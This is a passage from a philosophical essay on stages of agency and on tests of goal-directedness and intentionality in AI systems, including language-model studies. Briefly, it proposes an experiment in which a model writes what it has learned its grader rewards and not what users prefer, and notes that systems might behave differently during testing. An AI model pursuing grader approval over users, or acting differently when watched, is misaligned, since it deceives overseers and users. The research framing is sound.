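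List and Philip Pettit, who wrote a book on group agency in 2011, require much less of an agent. It needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. Their simple example is a robot that sets fallen bottles upright on a table. Pettit adds that an agent must pursue its goals flexibly in a variety of situations, which he thinks rules out a sunflower following the sun.

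Pettit's condition also rules out some groups of people who act together. Suppose strangers on a beach form a human chain to rescue a child from the sea. Nothing determines what this group would have done if the child had been stuck on a cliff, because it has no procedure for making new plans. A company has such procedures and keeps them when its staff change.

A group with a suitable procedure can even hold a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit illustrate this with a court of three judges, but the same can happen with machines. Suppose three drones must decide together whether to land, and landing is safe if and only if the ground is flat and dry.

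| | Flat? | Dry? | Safe to land? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Drone 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each drone is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict one another. Pauer-Studer (2016) explains in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* that List and Pettit have a general proof that no cleverer way of voting on each question separately can avoid this problem. No procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual views, give all members equal weight, settle each question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone, and always produce complete and consistent group views.

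One solution is for the drones to vote only on whether the ground is flat and whether it is dry, and to infer from those votes whether landing is safe. They then land, although two of the three calculated that landing was unsafe. An explanation of the landing has to mention the group's conclusion, because most of its members concluded the opposite.

If the drones also share a goal, such as delivering medicine, and can pursue it when the weather or the route changes, they could meet all of List and Pettit's basic conditions. Reynolds's flock does not meet them, because neither its script nor its boids represent the situation for the flock as a whole. The model ants come a little closer because the ground stores information that all of them use. But a cell's attractiveness both records where needles have lasted and draws workers there, so it does not separate how things are from the colony's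 goal.

Pettit's further conditions for human groups are harder for machines to meet. People must go along with the group intentionally, even if they have little choice, and the group must have a voice through which it can make and keep commitments. Pettit also regards ant colonies as agents, but he doesn't require ants to go along intentionally, so a group of drones could be the same kind of agent as an ant colony. A team of language-model agents could easily let one program speak for all of them, but its promises would commit the team only if they affected what the other programs did afterward.

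Pauer-Studer objects that List and Pettit's basic conditions describe only the mechanics of agency. In her view, the bottle robot is not a full agent and has beliefs and desires only metaphorically. A full agent must be able to ask whether its desires give it reasons to act, and a group agent must also choose a way of forming its views that suits its values. The drones cannot make that choice, since an engineer chose their voting procedure. This is a good reason not to call them a full agent, but it doesn't rule out placing them at a lower stage.

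### Whether complexity marks a stage

A system can be extremely complex and pursue no goal, so complexity alone does not place it between simple units and full agents. The earth's atmosphere has many interacting parts and produces storms that are not properties of any single part, yet List points out that we explain it better by physical laws than by beliefs and desires. A traffic jam has no goal either, although every driver in it is trying to get somewhere. If the drivers at the front speed away and the jam dissolves, nothing in it acts to restore it.

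A very simple system can have a goal, as a thermostat does in the behavioural sense. Even goal-directed control requires little complexity. If a planning program has only two actions to choose between, someone could work out its every choice by hand.

Complexity in behaviour can also come from outside the system. Reynolds found that a flock left to itself soon becomes monotonous, and that obstacles make its movements look more complex. He suggests that the complexity of real flocks may come largely from their natural surroundings. A person who judged the boids by how complex their flight looked might therefore rank the same program higher with obstacles than without them.

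More advanced agents will probably still be complex. A system that can use one piece of information for many purposes, or examine its own reasons, needs more parts and connections than a thermostat. But the additional parts matter only for what they enable the system to do. In Reynolds's basic program, doubling the number of boids quadruples the computation, yet the larger flock still has no goal. Storing one target in each boid adds very little to the program but gives the flock a destination.

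## Testing present AI systems for goals and intentions

Researchers have to infer a language model's goals from what it does or from patterns in its internal activity. They cannot read the goals directly, as they can read the destination of Reynolds's flock in its program, because training produces billions of unlabeled numbers.

A test for goals must do more than find a goal that the system's behaviour would serve, because there always is one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is), such as one that gives 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. By this standard, even a stone has the goal of staying where it is. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (Shimi, Campolo and Collman, 2021) discusses a common reply, that a goal must explain the behaviour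 better than a description that mentions no goal.

### Goals against mechanisms

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this reply into a calculation. They describe the same system in two ways. As a device, it follows rules that link inputs to outputs. As an agent, it does what best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. Each description gives a probability to the behaviour that an observer has seen. If the observer thought both equally likely beforehand, then

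P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the average probability of the behaviour over all the goals the observer considers, and M_device is the average over all the rules. A large set of rules will usually contain one that fits perfectly, but most of the others predict different behaviour and lower the average. M_agent can therefore be higher than M_device even when some rule fits the behaviour as well as any goal does.

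Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The balloons were the possible goals. A device's direction could depend only on its last move and on what was in the square ahead, which still allowed about 100 trillion sets of rules.

- When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description came out more than 200 million times as probable as the agent description.
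- When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable.
- When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, the agent description still won, because the balloon was hard to reach.
- When it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the device description won until the researchers allowed for a change of goal. The agent description then won easily.

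Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" between mechanical and goal-based description. Neither has much of an advantage, because "heat the room when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". They contrast the thermostat with the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well by reacting to the position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, far longer than "it wants to win".

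The method therefore measures behavioural goal-directedness and cannot detect goal-directed control. A chess program that looks up every move in a table would count as an agent too. The result also depends on which rules and goals the observer considers, as Orseau and colleagues accept. If one of the rules had been "take the shortest route to the magenta balloon", the device description would have done much better. With an unrestricted programming language, a device description can include a program that works out what an agent would do, so the goal description can never beat it by more than a fixed amount.

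### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe does not meet this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example against the method of Orseau and colleagues, which relies only on what a system actually did.

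In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance is only 0.3. If the experimenters then make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four, the two chances swap, and the mouse should try to go left to end up on the right. If it does so once it knows about the ice, it is an agent.

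The experimenters can also find out what the mouse's goal is by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese.

This test is close to the psychologists' test in which an action stops producing its outcome, but it is easier to pass because Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn about the ice through repeated trials. A model-free learner, which never predicts where a move will take it, would also switch to the left after enough failures. Their definition therefore covers more than goal-directed control.

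A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching on the heater even if the heater began to cool the room. Its designers, however, would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the trained program, because it no longer learns. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This gives some support to the view that a thermostat's goal belongs to its designers, but does not imply the same about a machine that adapts by itself.

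A language model's parameters are usually fixed after training too, but a user can describe a change to it in words. Suppose a language model that can run commands learns from its instructions that a command which used to copy files now deletes them. If it stops using the command to make copies, it has adapted to a new effect of its action without retraining, so by this definition it is an agent in at least that respect.

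The number of agents in a system can depend on how much detail is used to describe it. Some reinforcement learners consist of a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which picks the action that the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed causal diagram of such a system, since the critic aims at accurate estimates and the actor aims at high ratings. They find only one agent, which pursues reward, in a coarser diagram of the same system, and they regard both diagrams as accurate.

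### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' method only classifies a system as an agent or not, and someone must first decide which parts of the causal model count as mechanisms that an experimenter could change. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) show that the method can classify the same mouse either way, depending on how one draws the diagram. They instead propose scoring how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

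For a single choice between *n* options, the score is the average value of

log₂ P(choice | goal) − log₂ (1/*n*)

P(choice | goal) is the probability a forecaster gives to the option the system takes, if the forecaster knows the goal and assumes as little else as possible. A system can have a goal without being good at reaching it, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence and use the one that best predicts the system's choices.

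Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, and one of the two always leads to cheese. Someone who guesses at random gives each turn a probability of 0.5, and log₂ 0.5 is −1. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best forecast gives that turn a probability of 1. Since log₂ 1 is 0, the score is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit. If the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the best forecast gives that turn a probability of 0.9, and the score is

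0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1 ≈ 0.53 bits

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 0% | 1 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score because its choices can be predicted perfectly from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give such a mouse a negative score.

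A thermostat also gets the maximum score. If its goal is to keep the room near 19 degrees, it makes the better choice at every reading, switching the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Each choice is between two options, so it scores 1 bit per reading. Scores for separate choices add up, so a thermostat that takes a reading every minute scores 1,440 bits a day, while a woman who makes the right choice between two jobs scores 1 bit.

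Even the marble in its bowl can score 1 bit, if rolling left or right counts as its choice and reaching the bottom as its goal. This is because the method compares the goal only with a random guess, not with gravity, which predicts the marble's direction just as well. Orseau and colleagues' method treats the thermostat as a borderline case, Kenton and colleagues' method excludes it, and this method gives it the highest possible score.

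MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing the goal and not acting at random. There can be a great deal of evidence that a very simple system keeps a room warm, so such a system can score high without any error in the mathematics, which would make the score a poor way to rank agents.

A goal-directedness score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. When the researchers extended the goal from one square to three, the score of the best possible strategy fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. They also had an algorithm search for the goal that best predicted the agent's moves. The score for that goal stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares,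 as if the others were not part of the goal.

The choice of goal causes the most trouble with language models. If a goal can be about a system's own output, Shah's trick works again, and any system that always responds in the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little. Evaluators could score an agent that repairs software on an outcome outside the model, such as whether the tests pass, but this would not distinguish the goal of passing the tests from the goal of repairing the fault when the two always go together. The score applies only to the conditions under which it was measured, so the engineers could not have used it to discover that their maze learner was after the lamp and not the food.

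### How hard language models try

A language model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

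GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. The model measures blocks well enough to average 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures poorly but makes full use of its skill scores 1, even if its towers are short.

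The blocks in the experiment were simulated, and each was between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, with a typical error of about 10% each time, so averaging several measurements gave a better estimate. To test how well a model could measure, the researchers gave it a separate task of only estimating the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured that well throughout.

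In the first of three further tasks, the model received the heights of the blocks and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while the simulation replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with a passage from Wikipedia. The third combined all the earlier tasks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each task. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably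 measure them several times, and continued without doing so.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This order mostly held in a test of persistence, in which a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer did not matter made it do worse.

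Unlike the study that promised models preferred outcomes for good essays and translations, this design measures how much room for improvement a model has. But it measures only effort towards the goal in the prompt. A model that measures each block once may be pursuing another goal acquired in training, such as keeping its answers short. The design also doesn't test for goal-directed control, since nobody changed the value of a tall tower to see whether the model would stop building. Even a thermostat would presumably score 1, because it always makes full use of its limited abilities.

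### Keys that open nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to the psychologists' tests. They put GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, in a maze shown in full as a grid of text characters. It had to reach a goal square one step at a time. Over 3,000 runs, the share of its moves that lay on a shortest path fell as the mazes got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as going right.

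In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key to open it. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key. In another maze, two paths to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up this key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key.

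When the model picks up a useless key, it behaves somewhat like a rat that keeps pressing a lever after pressing has stopped making food more likely. The model may have learned from its training text that people in games collect keys, and this association may compete with its plan. But picking up the key can also be sensible, for instance if the model is unsure whether there will be a door later. Such uncertainty is less likely here than for a person in a real building, because the model could see the whole maze.

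The model left the key alone in the other 83% of runs, which suggests that the key's usefulness usually affected what the model did, as one would expect of goal-directed control. Results from one model in one kind of maze are limited evidence for any further conclusion, and even a small design change, such as a key that takes extra steps to reach, might change these numbers.

### The Functional Intentionality Test

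Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a test meant to measure intentional action, which none of the studies above sets out to do. The test would help regulators decide how closely to supervise an AI system. Stanford Law School's *The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT)* explains that the test is based on how courts infer what people intended from their conduct and its context, because nobody has direct access to a defendant's mind.

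Evaluators give the system between 0 and 4 points for each of five features:

- **Purpose:** its behaviour serves a stable objective.
- **Foresight:** it anticipates what its actions will lead to.
- **Volition:** it starts things by itself and does more than follow the prompt.
- **Temporal commitment:** it sticks to its objective over time and despite interruptions.
- **Coherence:** its steps and explanations fit together as means to an end.

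The average of the five numbers determines the level. A system that scores below 1 is at level 0, from 1 up to 2 at level 1, from 2 up to 3 at level 2, from 3 up to 3.6 at level 3, and 3.6 or above at level 4. Chiappetta and Mahari have not tested any real system. Their one example is an imaginary system that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer, which they estimate would score about 3.0.

The test's name is misleading if one takes intentionality to mean aboutness. The test checks whether a system behaves as people do when they act on purpose, and temporal commitment in particular resembles Bratman's idea of an intention. But showing all five features does not establish that a system's states are about anything or, if they are, that this aboutness is the system's own.

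The average also hides important differences. A system with 4 points for everything except foresight, for which it has none, scores 3.2 and reaches level 3, although it never considers what its actions will lead to. Small disagreements between evaluators can change the level too. If one evaluator takes a single point off the contract system, its score falls from 3.0 to 2.8 and it drops to level 2. A thermostat with full marks for purpose and temporal commitment, and nothing for the rest, would score 1.6. If an evaluator also gave it full marks for coherence because it switches consistently, it would score 2.4 and reach level 2, the same level as the contract system after losing a point.

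Chiappetta and Mahari call the thresholds provisional and acknowledge that nobody has shown evaluators would agree. They also warn that a system might behave differently during testing. More practically, they propose that designers can control each feature separately. Giving a system less memory between sessions should lower its temporal commitment, and limiting how far ahead it plans should lower its foresight. If that works, the same language model could be at level 1 in one product and level 3 in another, so the levels would classify products rather than models.

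### Behaviour as evidence of belief

Whether behaviour can show that a system has beliefs depends partly on what beliefs are. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, contrasts two views. Dispositionalists hold that a system's beliefs depend on how it is disposed to act, so its behaviour in enough different situations could show what it believes. Representationalists hold that beliefs require certain internal representations, which behaviour can at most suggest. Ward finds the evidence about language models inconclusive. The models do well on many tasks, but they may change their answers because of irrelevant features of the prompt, which is hard to explain if they have stable beliefs.

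The more useful experiments change one fact that should affect a system's behavior if it has a certain belief or intention. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies a test of intention that Ward and colleagues had proposed. Roughly, a system intended an outcome if it behaves differently when that outcome is certain to happen anyway. For example, a user tells GPT-4 that he is having a heart attack, and it tells him to call an ambulance. If it gives different advice when he says that an ambulance is already on the way, it intended to make him call one.

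The test gives the right result for Davidson's light switch example. A person who wants to see would still flip the switch if the prowler were already alert, but not if the light were already on, so they intended to light the room and not to alert the prowler. But the test is only a first approximation, and it is too permissive. A thermostat leaves the heating off if the sun has already warmed the room to 19 degrees, so by this test it intends to warm the room. GPT-4 might also give different advice only because people in its training text talk differently to someone waiting for an ambulance. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to secure outcomes in situations that the training text doesn't cover.

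Another experiment could change what a model believes about its grader, the program or person that scores its answers during training. Normally, an answer that scores well also satisfies the user, so researchers cannot tell whether a model is trying to get a high score or satisfy the user. They could separate these goals by teaching one copy of a model that its grader gives higher scores to short answers while its users prefer long ones, and teaching another copy the reverse.

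If each copy then wrote the kind of answer it had learned its grader wanted, that would be better evidence of something like belief and desire than good performance is, because what each copy had learned about the grader would help explain its answer. It would also point to a goal that nobody had put in the prompt, a kind of goal that Everitt and colleagues did not try to measure.

The experiment would not show that either copy had beliefs in Starzak and Newen's sense, because teaching a model that its grader wants short answers might simply make it write short answers. The evidence would be stronger if the model could also use the information for another purpose, such as advising someone else on how to get a high score or working out how to annoy the grader. The experiment would not establish higher-order intentionality either, because a model could do as well by representing only which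 answers get high scores, without any beliefs about the grader's mind.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs designed to extract a particular fact from that activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model reasoned about its next move, its activity contained less about the layout of the maze and more about the move itself.

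A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Stronger evidence would come from changing the model's internal map and seeing whether the model walks towards the goal's false position. Arghal and colleagues mention an earlier study of a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, which found an internal representation of the board that affected the model's predictions. Such a result, together with behaviour that changes in the right way, would satisfy many functionalists, but Searle could accept every measurement and still deny that the model understands where the goal is.

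### A condition on how systems process information

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, think that tests of agency should not rely on behaviour alone. The best poker player at a table may lose because of bad cards, and a person whose body cannot move may still have the capacity to act. They propose to look at how a system turns inputs into outputs, and distinguish three classes:

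- **Class I** systems react to the present input and have no memory. Apart from some noise, one could work out the input from the output.
- **Class II** systems can have memory and can change the input in ways that nobody could reverse, but they always do so by the same rule.
- **Class III** systems change the rule itself as a result of their own past activity.

Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, but not that all of them are. This is sensible, because a shoe that gradually moulds to a foot also responds differently because of its past. The condition is meant to rule systems out before they are tested for goal-directedness or intentionality, and it measures neither. Like Floridi and Sanders's adaptivity condition, it excludes a chess program that never learns, which Misselhorn would count as an agent.

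The classes are harder to apply than they look. Kagan and colleagues put ordinary thermostats in Class I, but they also list a type of on-off thermostat in Class II. Class II seems to fit their own definition better. A thermostat set to 19 degrees switches the heating on at both 12 and 16 degrees, so nobody could tell the exact temperature just from knowing the heating is on.

The line between Class II and Class III depends on what counts as the rule. A model-free learner changes its stored values after every reward. If those values are part of its rule, the rule changes and the learner is in Class III. If they are memory, a fixed rule updates and uses them, and the learner is in Class II. The same question arises for a language-model agent that fails a test, reads the error message and tries a different repair. The model's weights stay the same, but the text it has read changes how it responds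 to the next message.

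## Whether the criteria yield an ordered set of stages

Two careful people could put the same learner in different classes of Kagan and colleagues' scheme, because they might disagree about what counts as the learner's rule. A set of stages of agency needs to avoid this problem. It must also order the stages so that a system at a higher stage can do what systems at lower stages can do, and something more.

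### What an ordered classification needs

Swimming badges are a simple example of stages. A child who can swim a length can also float, each badge has its own test, and two instructors will normally give the same child the same badge. Stages of agency should meet similar requirements:

1. Each stage presupposes the one below it, so anything at the higher stage also has the capacities of the lower one.
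2. Each stage adds something that a test could detect.
3. One can place real systems without making arbitrary choices.

*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025), which classifies AI systems on eight scales, adds that the categories should be few, not overlap, and cover every system, including those with no agency. A ladder can easily do this if it has a bottom category for non-agents and each system goes on the highest rung it reaches. Dung also wants an account of agency to be informative about how agents differ.

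Goal-directedness and intentionality do not yet define a ladder, because each can mean more than one thing. The lower criterion may be behavioural goal-directedness or goal-directed control. The upper one has a lenient and a strict reading:

- **Lenient:** beliefs and desires explain the system's behaviour much better than a simple mechanical description does. This is close to Dennett's view. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses a similar test, asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view an AI system as an intentional agent.
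- **Strict:** the system acts on beliefs in Starzak and Newen's sense, which it can combine with different motives and revise in light of evidence.

Neither reading requires the system to reflect on its reasons, which would belong to a higher stage on Misselhorn's ladder.

The lenient reading of intentionality cannot form a stage above goal-directed control, because a system can satisfy it without having goal-directed control. A chess program that looks up every move in a table compares no outcomes, so it lacks goal-directed control. But its opponent would do best to assume that it wants to win, so on the lenient reading it is an intentional agent. The lenient reading can therefore only form a stage directly above behavioural goal-directedness.

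### The nine cases

The table applies both criteria, on both readings, to the nine test cases.

| Case | Behavioural goal-directedness | Goal-directed control | Intentionality (lenient) | Intentionality (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Yes, unless this takes a sensor | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| One unit of the flock | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whole flock | To some extent | No | No | No |
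| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Habit-learning program | Yes | No | Contested | No |
| Planning program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contested |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Contested | Yes | Contested |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chess program fails the strict reading because it uses its information only to play chess and never has to weigh evidence about where the pieces are. A poker program that inferred its opponents' cards from their bets would come a little closer to meeting it.

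Dung thinks it can be useful to interpret a reinforcement learner as trying to maximise its reward. That would make the habit-learning program an intentional agent on the lenient reading. But in a small maze, a list of turns predicts the program's behaviour just as well. If the same kind of program learned a video game with millions of situations, no short list would predict its behaviour, and "it is trying to score points" would become a useful explanation. The program would then move up a stage because its task was bigger, even though it chose its actions in the same way. This is a good reason not to base a stage on the lenient reading.

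The planning program keeps its map separate from the values of the places on it. It can use the same map to find food today and water tomorrow, and if it is still learning, it can correct the map when someone blocks a corridor. But it uses the map only to choose routes. It also may not identify the food in one corner as the food that used to be in another. Starzak and Newen expect a believer to group information about the same object. Whether the program counts as having beliefs depends on how many uses of the map, and how much grouping of information, one requires.

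The evidence that the language-model agent is goal-directed is mixed. In the maze experiments, a model usually ignored a key that opened nothing, but other models worked no better for outcomes they preferred. To test the agent that repairs software, a user could mention in passing, halfway through the job, that the company will delete the faulty feature tomorrow. An agent that carries on until the tests pass would resemble the overtrained rat, while one whose actions depend on the current value of the repair should stop or ask whether to continue.

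An agent that stopped making the repair when it became worthless might only be imitating people in its training text, so the experimenter would have to make the repair worthless in many unusual ways. The results so far make it more likely than not that some language-model agents have goal-directed control, but mazes drawn in text are a narrow basis for that conclusion.

The agent's possible beliefs are harder to judge. Suppose the agent concludes that a certain file contains the fault. It can use this conclusion to edit the file, warn the user or write a new test, and drop it when a test points elsewhere. That is much of what Starzak and Newen require. But language models are sensitive to irrelevant changes in a prompt, which suggests that any beliefs they have are less stable than a person's. The conclusion may also exist only as a sentence in the agent's log, so the agent might search the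 same file again if the software deleted that sentence.

Searle requires a system's beliefs to have meaning of their own. Anyone who accepts this requirement will put "No" in the last column for every machine that merely runs a program. The table omits the requirement because no test of behaviour would show whether a system meets it.

### Ladders with other rungs

Floridi and Sanders use neither criterion in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count a system as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous, and adaptable. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. They do not require free will or mental states.

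Figà-Talamanca's *From AI to Octopi and Back* illustrates these abilities with a self-driving car that learns of an obstacle and changes its route without telling the driver. The car reacts to the obstacle, reroutes without anyone's input, and adjusts its behaviour to its task.

Floridi and Sanders's account of agency leaves out goals, as Wissuchek and Zschech point out. Dung imagines a robot that chooses all its movements at random. If it also changed direction when it bumped into something and occasionally replaced its own rules with random new ones, it would meet all three of Floridi and Sanders's conditions without pursuing anything. The conditions also set a single threshold, so they don't rank the agents that meet them.

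Figà-Talamanca objects that an octopus's arm meets the conditions too. About three fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms, and a severed arm can keep its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus brings food to its mouth, the arm itself determines where to bend. But the arm's behaviour makes sense only as part of what the octopus does, so the arm is not an agent. Figà-Talamanca concludes that AI systems are likewise not agents independently of the people who use them.

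Adding behavioural goal-directedness to the conditions would not exclude the arm, because it can grasp food from many positions and adjust as it goes. The comparison with AI systems is less convincing, because a severed arm has no mouth to bring food to, whereas a chess program can finish its game after its user has left.

Longin agrees that agency needs more than one threshold. In his view, the broad concept of agency, under which even a cell can be an agent, includes every AI system, while Davidson's narrow concept includes none. Neither concept can distinguish a humanoid robot from a program that analyses medical data. He therefore proposes a scale with the broad concept at the bottom, the narrow one at the top, and other sets of criteria between them.

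His main candidate for the middle is a minimal theory of mind, an idea that Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly developed in 2013 to explain how young children and apes can keep track of what others believe without having a concept of belief. Suppose a girl puts her chocolate in a drawer and goes out, and her brother moves it to a cupboard. An observer with a minimal theory of mind can predict where she will look:

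1. The observer links the girl's movements to a goal, such as getting the chocolate.
2. It takes into account that she can act only on objects she has encountered.
3. It keeps track of where she last registered the chocolate, which was in the drawer.
4. It expects her to act as if the chocolate were still there.

Longin thinks few existing systems could do this. Ordinary rule-based and machine-learning systems do not track goals this way unless someone designs them to, and belief-desire-intention programs observe other agents without attributing goals to them. He expects more from systems that combine such a program with machine learning.

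A minimal theory of mind fits awkwardly as a middle stage because it is a social skill, which a system can have or lack at several levels of individual agency. The planning program in the maze has never encountered another agent, so it would have to stay at the lowest stage with the thermostat, even though it chooses its route by comparing outcomes. Conversely, a security system could track where each visitor last saw a parcel and predict where they will look for it, without being able to plan.

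Okasha distinguishes four concepts of an agent. A minimal agent does something, in the sense that the immediate cause of its behaviour is inside it. A rat does something when it moves its own paw, but not when a scientist moves the paw. An intelligent agent, as AI researchers use the term, senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. A rational agent, in the economist's sense, makes consistent choices, as if it were maximising some quantity. An intentional agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions.

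The first of Okasha's four concepts could give the stages a better minimum criterion. Gravity and the bowl push the marble back, so its return is not something it does, while the immediate cause of the heating coming on is inside the heating system. But the concept of a rational agent does not fit as a stage between the others. A tired shopper may inconsistently prefer apples to bread, bread to cheese, and cheese to apples. A program that always takes the highest item on a fixed list avoids this inconsistency, but it is not at a higher stage than the shopper. Okasha presents the four concepts as serving different purposes, and the middle two are in no particular order.

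*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes the classification in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook as five kinds of agents in order of increasing sophistication. The simplest kind follows fixed rules for reacting to what it senses, and the second also has a simple internal model. The third acts to reach a goal, and the fourth weighs how good different outcomes are. The fifth kind, learning agents, does not fit the order because almost any of the others can learn. For example, a thermostat can learn a family's routine without comparing outcomes.

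Robert Long and others proposed three ordered levels of agency in 2024 that avoid this problem, as part of an argument that AI systems may soon deserve moral consideration. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also accept or reject its own attitudes, and a rational agent can also judge whether they are justified and adopt principles to live by. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes is reflecting on a desire. If she decides that smoking near her children is wrong and makes it a rule never to do so, she is also exercising rational agency.

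These levels meet the first requirement by definition, because each adds an ability to the one before. They are harder to test for, because a language model can easily write that it rejects one of its desires, and an experimenter would have to find out whether writing this changes what it does next. Most machines in the table also get no further than the point where these levels begin, so the levels could add higher stages but would not help to sort the cases below.

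### Dung's five dimensions

Dung replaces the ladder with a profile. He places each system on five dimensions, and for goal-directedness and autonomy he describes both a minimal and a high level:

- **Goal-directedness:** this runs from behavioural goal-directedness to goal-directed control.
- **Autonomy:** the system can start acting by itself. A high level also requires it to rely more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in.
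- **Efficacy:** its actions affect the world without somebody else's help. A program that plays a video game has little efficacy, because its world is only virtual.
- **Planning:** it can make choices that depend on one another over time. At a minimum, it must have learned that an outcome can be worth reaching for the sake of what follows.
- **Intentionality:** it can act for reasons, which on his proposal may also require reflecting on them.

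A profile that rates each dimension of agency separately can show differences that a single sequence of stages hides. ChatGPT on its own has considerable cognitive abilities, but it acts only when prompted and can only produce text. Dung therefore denies it even minimal autonomy and efficacy. The same model has more efficacy inside a language-model agent, where it can change files directly.

Dung also says that one system has more agency than another overall if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This rule leaves some pairs of systems unordered. For example, people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, score high on four dimensions but, according to Dung, lack efficacy. A bacterium scores higher on efficacy because it moves and affects its surroundings unaided, so the rule does not rank the person above the bacterium.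 A ladder correctly ranks the person higher, because it orders systems by how they choose what to do, regardless of how much they can physically change.

Other profiles divide agency differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists intentionality as one component of goal-directed behaviour, along with the complexity of a system's goals and its resilience. The paper uses "intentionality" in the sense of the Functional Intentionality Test, which does not check for beliefs, so it only appears to reverse the order of Misselhorn's stages.

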